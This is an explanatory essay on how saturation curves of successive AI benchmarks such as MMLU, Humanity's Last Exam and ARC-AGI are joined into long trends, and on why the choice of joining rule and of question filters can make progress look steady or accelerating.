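# Chained Benchmark Saturation Curves and the Appearance of Steady AI Progress

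## What is a benchmark saturation curve, and how are several joined into one trend?

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. For example, ImageNet is a collection of over 14 million images, and a model's score is the share it identifies correctly. As models improve, the best score on a benchmark climbs towards the maximum until little room for improvement remains. Researchers then write a harder benchmark, on which the best score starts low and climbs again. A saturation curve shows the best score on one benchmark over time, and it is usually S-shaped. Joining the curves of successive benchmarks produces a longer trend called a chained curve. Chained curves can look smooth, even straight for years, although no single benchmark in the chain produces such a curve.

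The frontier means the best models available at a given date. A benchmark's floor is the score a model with no relevant ability would get, which is zero if it must produce its own answer and 25% if it guesses among four options. The ceiling is the score a perfect model would get, which is below 100% if some of the official answers are wrong. A benchmark is saturated when frontier models score so near the ceiling that it no longer separates them. ImageNet was saturated by 2022, when the best accuracy rose only 0.1 percentage points from the previous year's 91%, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Benchmarks Hit Saturation* (2023), an interview about the university's annual survey of AI.

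A model can exceed human level on a benchmark without saturating it. In the same survey, the best model on a test of questions about images scored 84.3%, above a human baseline of about 80%, but still had room to improve. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated only when the top models are tied near the ceiling. They call a tie well below the ceiling stagnation, because a new kind of model may later pull ahead.

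### Why the scores trace an S

The curve's shape comes largely from the mix of easy and hard tasks. Suppose a benchmark has 100 tasks, of which 5 are very easy, 20 fairly easy, 50 of medium difficulty, 20 hard and 5 very hard. Suppose also that each model passes every task up to its level of capability and fails the rest. Five successive models, each more capable than the last by the same amount, then score 5%, 25%, 75%, 95% and 100%. The gains of 5, 20, 50, 20 and 5 points match the number of tasks at each difficulty level, so they grow and then shrink even though capability rises steadily.

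With 20 tasks at each difficulty level, the same models' scores would have risen in a straight line. A benchmark made up of easy school exercises and hard research problems, with nothing in between, would give two steps separated by a flat stretch. The curve of score against capability is the cumulative distribution of task difficulty, which the benchmark's designer chose, knowingly or not.

Real models fail some easy tasks and pass some hard ones, which rounds off the corners. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, a study from the research group Epoch AI and Google DeepMind, write the relation as

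score = σ(α(C − D))

Here C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)) is the logistic function, which rises from 0 to 1 in an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. The more alike the tasks are in difficulty, the larger the benchmark slope α and the steeper the curve. Going from 10% to 90% takes a capability gain of about 4.4/α, so a benchmark with half the slope stays informative over twice the range of capability. Ho and colleagues chose this curve for its simplicity, and they acknowledge that real scores can start above zero because of guessing and level off below 100% because of errors in the test.

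The formula relates score to capability, not to time, so scores follow an S-curve over time only if capability rises fairly evenly. A sudden jump in capability would steepen the curve, and a lull would flatten part of it. Someone who sees only the scores cannot tell whether a steep rise came from faster progress or from many tasks of similar difficulty.

### The life of one benchmark: MMLU

Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) went through the whole cycle in about five years. Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues introduced it in *Measuring Massive Multitask Language Understanding* (2020) because models had saturated its predecessors so quickly. The top models passed human performance within a year on GLUE, a 2018 collection of language tasks, and in about the same time on SuperGLUE, its harder replacement. MMLU consists of 15,908 four-option questions in 57 subjects, which students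 gathered from free online sources. The questions range in difficulty from elementary school to professional examinations in medicine and law.

| Model | Year of the score | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | – | 25.0% |
| GPT-2, with extra training on question answering | 2020 | 32.4% |
| GPT-3 | 2020 | 43.9% |
| UnifiedQA | 2020 | 48.9% |
| Chinchilla | 2022 | 67.6% |
| GPT-4 | 2023 | 86.4% |
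| GPT-4o | 2024 | 88.7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 2025 | 90.2% |

When MMLU was released, most models scored near 25%, the level expected from random guessing. The three smaller versions of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, were all within about a point of it. The largest version scored 43.9%, which histories of MMLU often use as their starting point, although the best model in the original paper was UnifiedQA, a smaller system specialised in answering questions. Scores then rose steeply. DeepMind's Chinchilla, the subject of *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022), beat the 63.4% that expert forecasters had expected for June 2023 more than a year early. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gave scores of 86.4% for GPT-4 and 70.0% for its predecessor, GPT-3.5.

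The best MMLU score rose 37.5 points in the two and a half years from UnifiedQA to GPT-4, but less than six points over the next two years. The highest score in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-4.1 in the API* (April 2025) is 91.8%, for the reasoning model o1. AI companies stopped reporting MMLU scores after that, as the journalist Timothy B. Lee recounts in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (2026).

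Faulty questions account for much of the remaining gap to 100%. In *Are We Done with MMLU?*, Gema, Leang and colleagues (2024) had 14 experts recheck 5,700 of the questions and estimated that 6.49% of the full set contain errors. In virology, 57% of the sampled questions were faulty. Some questions have the wrong answer marked as correct, some have two right answers, and one econometrics question refers to an "equation 16" that it doesn't include. These errors limit a model's score to about 93.5%, unless it matches wrong answer keys by luck or because it saw them in training. In professional law and formal logic, some models did at least as well on the faulty questions as on the sound ones, which Gema and colleagues thought may be a sign of memorisation. The errors also affect how models rank. When the researchers removed the faulty virology questions, the largest Llama 3.1 model moved from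 sixteenth place to a tie for first.

Differences in test conditions also make the plateau harder to identify. Stanford CRFM's *Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU) on HELM* (2024) reports that Google's Gemini Ultra scored 90.04% with an elaborate prompting method and 83.7% with the usual five worked examples. That 6.3-point difference is larger than the entire gain in the top score from GPT-4 to o1.

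Whether MMLU counts as saturated in a strict sense depends on an assumption about noise. Akhtar and colleagues compare the best and fifth-best models on a benchmark and call them tied if the gap is under 1.96 standard errors. MMLU's test set has 14,079 questions. If each one counts as an independent trial, two models near 90% are tied only if they are within 0.7 points of each other. By default, Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, so that a few enormous benchmarks do not look artificially precise, and this widens the margin to 7.6 points. Lee gives the range of frontier scores since 2024 as 88% to 93%, which is a tie under the square-root rule but a clear difference under the plain question count. The choice of rule also affects their headline finding, that 29 of 60 language benchmarks show high or very high saturation, more than it affects their ranking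 of the benchmarks. When they switched to the plain question count, the ranking barely changed, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same one of five saturation bands, and most of the others moved to a neighbouring band.

### Three ways of joining the curves

The simplest is to lay many curves over one another on a common vertical axis. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021), in *Dynabench*, published the best-known chart of this kind, with each benchmark's initial performance at minus one and human performance at zero. Douwe Kiela and three co-authors redrew it in 2023 for the company Contextual AI, with newer benchmarks and an explicit formula:

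rescaled score = (X − H) / |S − H|

X is the score to convert, H is the human score, and S is the best score in the paper that introduced the benchmark. For MMLU, S is UnifiedQA's 48.9%, and H could be the 89.8% that Hendrycks and colleagues estimated for experts. GPT-4 then scores −0.08 and GPT-4.1 scores +0.01, just above human level. But Hendrycks and colleagues also tested non-specialists hired online, who got 34.5%. If H were 34.5%, MMLU's starting point would be +1, well above human level when the benchmark was released.

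The overlay gives a fair picture of how long each benchmark lasted. Models took decades to reach the human line on older benchmarks and a few years on recent ones. Kiela and his co-authors note that scientists and publications used the chart as quick proof that progress was accelerating. The chart is weaker evidence of acceleration than it looks, because the distance to the human line differs between benchmarks. A score of −0.5 marks the halfway point on all of them, so a steep line may mean fast progress or a short distance. Testing practice also affects the curves. Some newer benchmarks have slightly less steep curves in the 2023 update, which links this to the switch to testing models with few or no examples.

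Splicing joins benchmark curves end to end, so that the new curve takes over where the old one flattens. This requires a way to convert scores on one benchmark into scores on the other. In early 2025 Dan Hendrycks and others released Humanity's Last Exam, a much harder successor to MMLU. OpenAI's o3-mini, at its high setting, was the best model on it at release with 13.4%, as Lee reports, and OpenAI lists the same model at 86.9% on MMLU. On a chart of raw scores, the best models would seem to get much worse overnight. Someone joining the curves can line up the two scores because they belong to the same model, but one shared model doesn't determine how many points on the new exam equal one point on the old, and the slope of the joined line depends on that ratio.

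A statistical index joins benchmarks through many shared models at once. Ho and colleagues fit their logistic formula to 1,324 scores of 179 models on 38 benchmarks. The fit gives every model a capability number, so even two models never tested on the same benchmark can be compared. Epoch AI's regularly updated Epoch Capabilities Index grew out of this method. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), a study of quality-adjusted prices for AI services, builds a similar number because benchmarks "saturate and retire" within the period it covers.

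### What kind of scale the joined line has

Describing a trend as steady, faster or exponential means comparing the sizes of gains, and only some scales allow that. In *On the Theory of Scales of Measurement* (1946), the psychologist S. S. Stevens classified scales by how their numbers can be transformed without losing information. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Measurement in Science* gives standard examples. An ordinal scale gives only order. The Mohs scale, for instance, ranks minerals from 1 to 10 by hardness, but the step from 3 to 4 need not equal the step from 8 to 9. On an interval scale, such as degrees Celsius, equal differences in the number mean equal differences in the thing measured, but the zero is a convention. A ratio scale, such as length in metres, also has a true zero, so "twice as long" makes sense.

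Suppose the frontier score is 10, 20 and 30 in three successive years, which looks like steady progress. If the scale is only ordinal, we can square the numbers because that keeps their order, and the series becomes 100, 400 and 900, which looks like acceleration. Taking square roots instead would make it look like a slowdown. All three versions contain the same information, so calling progress "steady" is meaningless on an ordinal scale. On an interval scale, we can change only the unit and the zero point, so equal steps stay equal, as when 10, 20 and 30 °C become 50, 68 and 86 °F.

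An interval scale can support the claim that progress is exponential in the sense that gains are growing by a constant factor, but the claim that "capability doubles every year" needs a scale with a true zero. For example, temperatures of 10, 20 and 40 °C seem to double each time, but in Fahrenheit they are 50, 68 and 104. The second gap is twice the first on both scales.

A percentage score accurately counts the questions answered, but as a measure of capability it is at best ordinal, meaning it can rank models but not show how far apart they are. A point gained at the difficulty level where most tasks fall may reflect a very different improvement from a point gained among the last hard tasks. MMLU scores rose 42.5 points from GPT-3 to GPT-4 and 3.8 points from GPT-4 to GPT-4.1, but this does not show that the first improvement in capability was eleven times the second.

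Fitted indices appear to do better. In the model of Ho and colleagues, shifting or rescaling all the capability numbers leaves the predicted scores unchanged, and an interval scale permits only those two changes. But the equal intervals come from the assumed logistic curve. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025) sets out both sides of an old argument about this in educational testing, and *Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) restates it for newer AI tests. Critics hold that stretching the fitted abilities in any way that preserves their order gives an equally valid model, provided the assumed curve changes to match. Defenders reply that the logistic version has a concrete meaning, because on a given benchmark an equal step in capability always multiplies the odds of passing (the chance of passing divided by the chance of failing) by the same factor.

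Perrier (2025) complains in *Towards Measurement Theory for Artificial Intelligence* that AI evaluators rarely engage with questions of this kind. Stevens was more tolerant of psychologists who averaged ordinal scores as if the intervals were equal. He allowed that the practice often led to fruitful results but advised caution with the conclusions. Both positions leave room for an index that is useful for ranking models and for rough forecasts. A claim that progress sped up in a particular year also requires equal steps in log-odds to be equal steps in capability, and the fit of the curve to the scores cannot establish that.

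## How can joined S-curves produce a straight line or an exponential?

To join two saturation curves, a chart-maker must decide how a gain on the old benchmark compares with a gain on the new one. That depends on the difficulty step, which is how much harder the new benchmark is. Difficulty steps are hard to measure, so the chart-maker may use simple arithmetic on the scores instead. That arithmetic can produce a straight line or an exponential by itself.

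### Adding the gains or multiplying them

Suppose the best score on every benchmark climbs from 10% to 90% in two years. Researchers then introduce a harder benchmark, on which the same models score 10%, and the climb starts again. Each benchmark adds 80 points, so the running total is 80 after two years, 160 after four and 240 after six. On a chart, these totals lie on a straight line that rises 40 points a year.

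The same scores can also give an exponential. The best score on the first benchmark grew ninefold, from 10% to 90%. If the chart-maker rescales each later benchmark so that its 10% sits level with the previous one's 90%, the ninefold rises multiply. The total gain is 9-fold after two years, 81-fold after four and 729-fold after six, which is equivalent to tripling every year.

Both totals depend only on the scores at which each benchmark starts and ends, and on how long it lasts. Neither calculation uses the difficulty step, so the totals would be the same whether the second benchmark were slightly or vastly harder than the first. The two charts show the same data, since taking the logarithm of the exponential turns it back into a straight line.

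Two years is a long life for a benchmark. Epoch AI's podcast episode *Are AI benchmarks doomed?* estimates that most benchmarks are useful for months, and very good ones for a year or two. If every benchmark lasted six months, the same two rules would give a gain of 160 points or 81-fold growth each year.

Multiplication is also very sensitive to the starting score. *Towards More Standardized AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends that frontier models start at 0.1% to 10% on a new benchmark. Within that range the additive total hardly changes, but the multiplicative one changes enormously:

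| Starting score | Points added by the time the score reaches 90% | Growth per benchmark | Growth over three benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 80 | 9-fold | 729-fold |
| 1% | 89 | 90-fold | 729,000-fold |
| 0.1% | 89.9 | 900-fold | 729 million-fold |

On a benchmark of 1,000 questions, one more correct answer raises the starting score from 0.1% to 0.2% and cuts the growth factor from 900 to 450.

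*Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) proves that in a model that multiplies a fixed set of S-curves, growth is exponential at first and levels off once the last curve passes its midpoint. But a chain of benchmarks has no last curve as long as designers keep adding tests.

Real scores from MMLU and Humanity's Last Exam show how much the rule matters. If the chain switches benchmarks at o3-mini, it rises from 48.9% to 86.9% on MMLU, then continues from 13.4% on Humanity's Last Exam. Lee reports in the newsletter Understanding AI that Google's Gemini 3.1 led with 44.7% about a year after the exam's release. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* also reports a 30-point gain on the exam in one year. The MMLU part of this chain covers about 4.4 years, and the second part covers about one year.

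| Joining rule | Change on MMLU | Change on Humanity's Last Exam | Apparent speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the points gained | +38.0 points | +31.3 points | about 3.5 times |
| Multiply the growth in scores | 1.8-fold rise | 3.3-fold rise | about 9 times |
| Multiply the cuts in error rate | 3.9-fold cut | 1.6-fold cut | about 1.4 times |

For the two multiplicative rules, the speed-up compares doubling or halving times. Scores took 5.3 years to double on MMLU and about 7 months on the new exam. Error rates took 2.2 years to halve on MMLU and about a year and a half on the new exam. A writer could therefore show dramatic acceleration by choosing the second rule, or near-steady progress by choosing the third. None of the three rules measures how fast capability grew, because none accounts for the difference in difficulty between the exams.

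### Why the joined curve looks so smooth

A chain of S-curves usually rises without long flat stretches because neighbouring curves overlap. The new benchmark's score is already rising while the old one's is levelling off. Without this overlap, the chain could look like a staircase, steep during each benchmark and flat at each changeover.

The size of the remaining bumps follows from the spacing and width of the curves. Imagine a long chain of benchmarks whose difficulties lie a distance d apart on the capability scale. Each has a logistic curve of width s = 1/α, so the climb from 10% to 90% takes a capability gain of about 4.4s. Adding all the scores together gives a total whose slope, away from the two ends of the chain, is approximately

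slope = (1/d) × [1 + w × cos(2πC/d)], with w = 2x/sinh(x) and x = 2π²s/d

C is the frontier's capability, and sinh(x) = (e^x − e^(−x))/2. The first part, 1/d, is the average slope, because the total rises by one whole benchmark, or 100 points, each time capability rises by d. The cosine makes the slope swing above and below that average once per benchmark, and w is the size of the swing.

The derivation starts from the slope of a single logistic curve, which is a bump, highest at the midpoint and close to zero at both ends. Identical bumps placed d apart add up to a pattern that repeats every d, and any such pattern is a constant plus waves of length d, d/2, d/3 and so on. The height of each wave depends on the Fourier transform of a single bump, which is how strongly the bump contains that wavelength. For the logistic bump at wavelength d, the transform is x/sinh(x), and the wave's height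 is twice that. The formula leaves out the shorter waves, which are much smaller.

Narrow bumps leave dips between them, which fill in as the bumps get broader. The table gives three cases. The swing is half the difference between the steepest and shallowest slopes, as a share of the average slope. In each case, the formula comes within one percentage point of the swing.

| s/d | Rise from 10% to 90%, as a share of the spacing | Swing in the slope | Slope, where the average is 1 | Farthest the total strays from a straight line |
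|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.66 | 62% | 0.44 to 1.68 | 10 points |
| 0.25 | 1.10 | 14% | 0.86 to 1.14 | 2.3 points |
| 0.5 | 2.20 | 0.2% | 0.998 to 1.002 | 0.03 points |

When s/d is 0.15, the old benchmark passes 90% well before the new one reaches 10%, and progress in between barely changes either score. At 0.25, the new benchmark reaches 10% just before the old one reaches 90%. At 0.5, at least two benchmarks are in the middle of their climb at any time, and the bumps almost disappear. Because sinh(x) grows exponentially, a small increase in overlap greatly reduces the swing. Doubling s/d from 0.25 to 0.5 makes it about 70 times smaller.

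Even the worst of these cases would look fairly straight on a chart, although the slope nearly quadruples and falls back again with every benchmark. A chain of ten benchmarks is 1,000 points high, so a deviation of 10 points is 1% of the height, not much more than the thickness of the line.

Real saturation curves are only roughly logistic. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, fitted three shapes to the best scores over time on five benchmarks. A logistic curve fitted best for MMLU and for GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. A lopsided S-curve fitted best for HumanEval, a programming test, and a straight line for the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH. Each fit used only seven to ten scores, and on MMLU the logistic curve narrowly beat the straight line. The exact shape matters little to the joined curve, because straight ramps laid end to end make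 a perfectly straight line and broad overlap smooths out most other shapes.

Uneven spacing matters much more. Where designers have crowded several benchmarks into a narrow range of difficulty, the total climbs steeply, because a small gain in capability solves all of them. Where they have left a wide gap, it climbs slowly. The total is really a count of solved benchmarks, with part credit for those still in progress. Plotted against time, its slope is the turnover, the rate at which models saturate benchmarks and researchers replace them. A straight line therefore means that turnover was constant. (The same sums apply to successive technologies with S-curves of their own, but there the curves can all measure one thing, such as speed or cost.)

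### Three histories that give the same line

Tests can be solved and replaced at a constant rate under very different histories of capability. Suppose designers launch one test every year, and frontier models solve each one a year after its launch. Suppose also that capability has a true scale, which nobody in the example can see. A test counts as solved when frontier models' capability reaches the level the test requires.

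| | Steady | Slowing | Accelerating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability at the start | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| After one year | 20 | 14 | 30 |
| After two years | 30 | 17 | 70 |
| After three years | 40 | 20 | 150 |
| Distance of each new test above the frontier at launch | 10, 10, 10 | 4, 3, 3 | 20, 40, 80 |
| Tests solved per year | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Capability rises by 10 units over three years in the slowing history and by 140 in the accelerating one. Yet all three histories produce the same public record, in which a new test appears every year, is hard at launch and is solved twelve months later. If scores on each test go from 10% to 90%, adding the gains gives 240 points in every history, and multiplying them gives 729-fold growth. The histories differ only in how far ahead of the frontier each test was, which the scores used for splicing do not measure.

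The example may seem to require designers who can see the future, but ordinary incentives push in the same direction. Esposito and Zhang (2026), in *The Benchmark Ceiling*, model how well a single question separates the best systems:

discriminating power = φ(θ − c) × (1 − z)

Here θ is the question's difficulty and c is the capability of the frontier. The last term, z, runs from 0 to 1 and measures how predictable the question has become, for instance because it has leaked into training data. The function φ is largest when θ equals c, because every leading model passes a much easier question and every model fails a much harder one. A designer who wants an informative test must therefore aim near the frontier. The more progress there is in a year, the larger the jump in difficulty from the last useful test to the next. Esposito and Zhang call the resulting cycle a "benchmark treadmill".

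Even when designers aim tests near the frontier, how long a test lasts depends on its slope and the pace of progress. Suppose designers launch every test when the best model scores 5% and retire it when the best model scores 95%. With a logistic curve, that climb takes a capability gain of 5.9/α, where α is the benchmark slope. If every test has the same slope, each requires the same gain, so faster progress would shorten the tests' lifetimes. To keep every test going for exactly a year in the accelerating history, designers would have to halve the slope each time the yearly gain doubled, by drawing tasks from a range of difficulty twice as wide.

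Designers probably do some of this, since seeing a benchmark saturate within months gives them a reason to include some much harder tasks in the next one. But nothing guarantees that they widen the range of difficulty by the right amount. The three histories show that a steady line is possible under any of them, but not how likely each history is.

### What a benchmark's lifetime can reveal

One relation underlies all of these examples:

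benchmark lifetime = difficulty step ÷ speed of capability

The lifetime here is the time between solving one benchmark and solving the next. It equals the step, which is how far capability had to rise in between, divided by the average speed of that rise. Turnover is the inverse, speed divided by step. Anyone can look up the lifetime, but not the step or the speed, so a change in lifetime has many possible explanations.

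Claims about turnover often skip this point. Stanford HAI reports that evaluations meant to be challenging for years now saturate in months, and it is natural to take this as a sign that progress has sped up. Suppose that lifetimes really did fall from 24 months to 6. The implied change in speed depends on what happened to the steps:

| Size of the new steps compared with the old | Implied change in the speed of capability |
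|---|---|
| Twice as large | 8 times faster |
| The same | 4 times faster |
| Half as large | 2 times faster |
| A quarter as large | No change |
| An eighth as large | Half as fast |

The contrast between "years" and "months" also partly reflects the difference between what designers expected and what happened. If a test was supposed to last five years and lasted one, its designers were wrong. They may have underestimated how fast models would improve or overestimated how hard their questions were.

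Sources also disagree about the lifetimes. Contextual AI's *Plotting Progress in AI* reports that SuperGLUE lasted an even shorter time than GLUE, but Esposito and Zhang cite eighteen months for models to surpass humans on it. The first account suggests that turnover was speeding up in those years, while the second leaves room for a slowdown. Even if the dates were settled, inferring acceleration from a shorter lifetime would require knowing that the step in difficulty from GLUE to SuperGLUE was at least as large as the step before it. SuperGLUE was harder than GLUE, but that shows only that the step was greater than zero.

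Turnover is informative when something other than the models' own progress fixes the steps. Ho and colleagues simulate such a case, in which capability and benchmark difficulty rise at the same rate until the start of 2027. Capability then improves twice as fast, while difficulty keeps rising at the old rate. With their example values, the best models would catch up with the tests in about a year and score around 50% on new ones on the day of release. Shrinking benchmark lifetimes would then be a direct sign of acceleration. For real benchmarks, however, they warn that a burst of saturation can mislead, because nobody knows the benchmarks' slopes or relative difficulties in advance.

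Writing a set of tests all at once and keeping them secret would also help, because later models could not influence the steps in difficulty between them. The steps might still be uneven, so one test's short lifetime would prove little, but there would be no reason for them to grow just when progress sped up. Designers could also grade tasks by something outside AI, such as how long they take people, so that the unit for measuring the steps doesn't depend on AI performance.

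Comparing two groups of models on the same pair of tests avoids the problem, because the step between the tests is the same for both groups and cancels out. If the best proprietary models took 12 months to get from solving one benchmark to solving the next, and the best open models later took 9 months, the open models covered that stretch of capability a third faster, however long it was. This assumes that the questions had not leaked into the open models' training data in the meantime, which is a real risk for the group that comes second. The comparison also doesn't show whether the frontier was speeding up.

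Turnover is least informative when designers base each test on current models' performance and adjust its range so that it stays useful for about as long as the last one. Lifetimes then reflect the designers' target. Faster progress would show up as a larger difficulty step from one test to the next.

Actual practice probably lies somewhere in between. If capability improves four times as fast and designers respond by doubling the steps, benchmark lifetimes fall by half. An observer who assumes constant steps would correctly infer that progress had sped up, but would think it had only doubled in speed. A slowdown would also look milder than it was. This holds only if steps grow when progress is fast and shrink when it is slow. If they shrink for an unrelated reason, such as a fashion for frequent small updates to existing benchmarks, lifetimes fall even if progress hasn't accelerated.

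### What the chain still proves

The order of events does not depend on any of these unknowns. If frontier models failed a sound test at launch and later ones pass it, capability on that kind of task has risen. A run of such cases rules out a complete halt, since models that had stopped improving would pass no new tests. It also limits how slow progress could have been. Designers can hide a slowdown by making each new test a smaller step up in difficulty, but only until the steps are too small to distinguish from random variation in the scores.

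*The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025) collected developer-reported scores on 52 benchmarks and counted a benchmark as passed when at least one family of models reached 80%. Models had passed 27 of them, including nearly all of those released before 2025. An 80% pass mark is looser than saturation, and leaked questions may have inflated some of the scores, as the study acknowledges, but leakage would have to be extensive to explain the whole pattern.

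Ranking models across the chain also requires assuming that the benchmarks measure roughly the same thing. If model B beats model A on an old benchmark, and model C beats model B on a new one, we can conclude that C is more capable than A only if that assumption holds. Krakauer tested it by comparing scores on eight benchmarks and found that models that did well on one tended to do well on the others. All 28 pairs of benchmarks were positively correlated, with an average correlation of 0.82, where 1 would be a perfect match.

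Part of that agreement arises because early models do poorly on everything and late ones do well on everything, which raises the correlations, as Krakauer points out. Among models of the same period, the common order is weaker. On four of the benchmarks, a single dimension accounted for 92% of the variation between models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% of the variation between those released after reasoning models appeared in September 2024. The second figure comes from four models, so it is weak evidence. The chain is a safe basis for ranking GPT-4 above GPT-3, but a poor guide to which of two current models is better when one excels at mathematics and the other at recalling facts.

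Earlier tests also stay solved in the sense that a record score cannot fall. But developers stop running benchmarks once they saturate, so it is harder to check whether each new model could still match the old records. In Krakauer's table of 39 models and 14 benchmarks, only 42% of the cells contain a score, and many of the missing scores are for later models on early tests such as HellaSwag and WinoGrande. The evidence that those models can still pass the early tests is mostly indirect. They do well on harder tests, and scores on different tests tend to rise together.

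## Who decides how hard each new benchmark is, and when is it replaced?

Benchmark designers choose the starting difficulty, usually by testing draft questions on the best available models. They discard the questions that those models answer correctly, so the best score at launch is low however capable the models are. Later, the designers, an AI company or a firm that ranks models decides that the benchmark is no longer useful, often well before the best score nears 100%.

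### Keeping only the questions that models fail

Humanity's Last Exam has the best-documented difficulty filter. The Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit, and the data company Scale AI offered $500,000 in prizes for expert questions with short, checkable answers. *Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes how the organisers tested each submission on several leading models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and o1. A question with an exact answer went forward only if every model got it wrong, but a multiple-choice question could go forward if one model got it right, because that might have been a lucky guess.

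The filter rejected about four in five of the more than 70,000 submissions, leaving about 13,000, according to *Humanity's Last Exam*, Scale Labs' official results page. Human review and later corrections reduced these to 2,500 public questions. Some submissions may have been repeated attempts at the same question, but the exam would clearly have been much easier if the same experts' questions had not been filtered.

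GPT-4o scored 2.7% on the finished exam, Claude 3.5 Sonnet 4.1% and o1 8.0%. Phan and colleagues acknowledge that low scores are partly by design. The scores are above zero because models are inconsistent and may pass a question they failed during filtering. Suppose a model has no chance on half of the draft questions and a 50% chance on each of the others. It gets a quarter of the draft right, and the designers remove those questions. The same model then scores about 17% on the finished test, although it failed every one of those questions during filtering. This is why Phan and colleagues warn against reading much into small gains near zero.

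Models that the organisers didn't use to filter the questions have a further advantage, because the filtering didn't remove questions that only those models can answer. OpenAI released o3-mini after the filtering. It had the best early score, 13.4%, and this advantage may explain part of its lead over o1.

The practice predates Humanity's Last Exam. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes BIG-Bench as a collection of 204 language tasks by 450 authors. In 2022, researchers picked 23 of these tasks for a subset called BIG-Bench Hard, and *Invalid Logic, Equivalent Gains* (2023) lists their rules. They excluded tasks with more than three subtasks, fewer than 103 examples, no human scores or no simple way of marking the answers. They also excluded every task on which the best reported model beat the average human rater, so a task could remain even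 if models did fairly well on it. The result also depended on how testers asked the questions, since models fell short of the human average when asked to answer directly, without working through the problem first.

*BIG-Bench Extra Hard* (2025) came closer to choosing its launch score directly. It rewrote or replaced each task until two reference models from Google, Gemini 1.5 Flash and an early Gemini 2.0 reasoning model, both scored below 70% on it. A limit of 50% would have produced a harder benchmark from the same ideas.

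All these filters set a lower limit on difficulty but no upper limit. A question that every current model fails may be just beyond them or far beyond. The launch score therefore gives little indication of how long a benchmark will last or how much harder it is than its predecessor.

### Expert tiers and the need to separate the leaders

Designers can also ask experts to judge difficulty. FrontierMath, Epoch AI's set of advanced mathematics problems, has four tiers, and tier 4 is the hardest. In early 2026 Claude Opus 4.5 scored below 10% on that tier. The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems* reports that by the middle of the year Claude Fable 5 scored 88% on a revised version of tier 4 and 87% on tiers 1 to 3. For this model, the tier that experts considered hardest was no harder than the rest. Expert tiers are useful for measuring difficulty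 steps because they don't depend on models' scores, but they measure what is hard for people, which may not be hard for models.

Firms that rank models need tests on which the leading models get different scores. In October 2026, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis (2026) announced a new version of its combined index, which includes CritPt, a set of research-level physics questions. The latest edition of CritPt has 70 questions, but seven frontier models had solved 30 of them in all five attempts, so the firm scores models only on the other 40.

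Dropping the 30 easy questions changes the scores even though the models' abilities stay the same. GPT-6 Astra gets 72% on the 40 hard questions, and Claude Opus 5.5 gets 61%. If both can still solve the easy ones, they would score 84% and 78% on the full set. Dropping the easy questions therefore lowers the top score by 12 points and widens the gap between the two models from 6 points to 11.

A stricter marking scheme can have the same effect without removing any questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) presents 544 prompts that people find easy, chosen partly because a frontier model's failure on them would be surprising. The top five models pass 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt, which would normally count as saturation. The prompts come in families of four, and when a model must succeed consistently across a family, the top five average 85.8%.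 Most of that drop is arithmetic, because four independent attempts with a 97% chance each would all succeed only 89% of the time. The stricter score is still useful to anyone who needs a reliable system, but it gives scores on the benchmark more room to rise without any harder questions.

A low score at launch is also good publicity for a benchmark. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) introduces its test of high-value professional work as "a true frontier-level benchmark: even the best model scores just 12%". That score could come from hard tasks or strict marking, and it doesn't show how far the tasks are beyond what current models can do.

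### The ARC-AGI tests

The ARC-AGI series' designers look for puzzles that people can solve without specialist knowledge but models can't. *ARC-AGI-2* (Chollet et al., 2025) reported a score of 3% for OpenAI's o3, then one of the leading models. *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026) introduced the next test, on which people could solve every environment and frontier models scored under 1%. Zvi Mowshowitz collected the latest results in two newsletter posts from November 2026, *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* and *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*.

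| Test | Date | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-2 | May 2025 | o3 | 3% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 95.8% |
| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | Frontier models at launch | Under 1% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% |
| ARC-AGI-3, standard setup | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% |
| ARC-AGI-3, setup adapted for OpenAI's models | November 2026 | GPT-6.2 Astra | 100% |

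Astra gained almost 30 points from the adapted setup, more than three times the gap between Astra and Fable 5.2 on the standard one. The setup also determines how long the test lasted. ARC-AGI-3 went from launch to a perfect score in eight months with the adapted setup, but nobody has solved it yet with the standard one.

The first ARC-AGI test shows that a benchmark isn't necessarily finished when progress on it stops. Akhtar and colleagues use it in their conference slides as their example of stagnation that ended with a later breakthrough.

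### Replacement before saturation

SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 real problems from open-source software projects, was for some time the standard test of AI programming. A model solves a problem if its code change passes a set of automatic tests. In February 2026 OpenAI argued that the benchmark had lost its value. According to Epoch AI's September 2026 account, OpenAI's reasons were that models had seen some of the problems in training and that many of the tests it audited rejected correct solutions. Akhtar and colleagues add that some tests were too narrow, requiring one particular way of writing the solution, and others too wide, checking for features the problem never mentioned.

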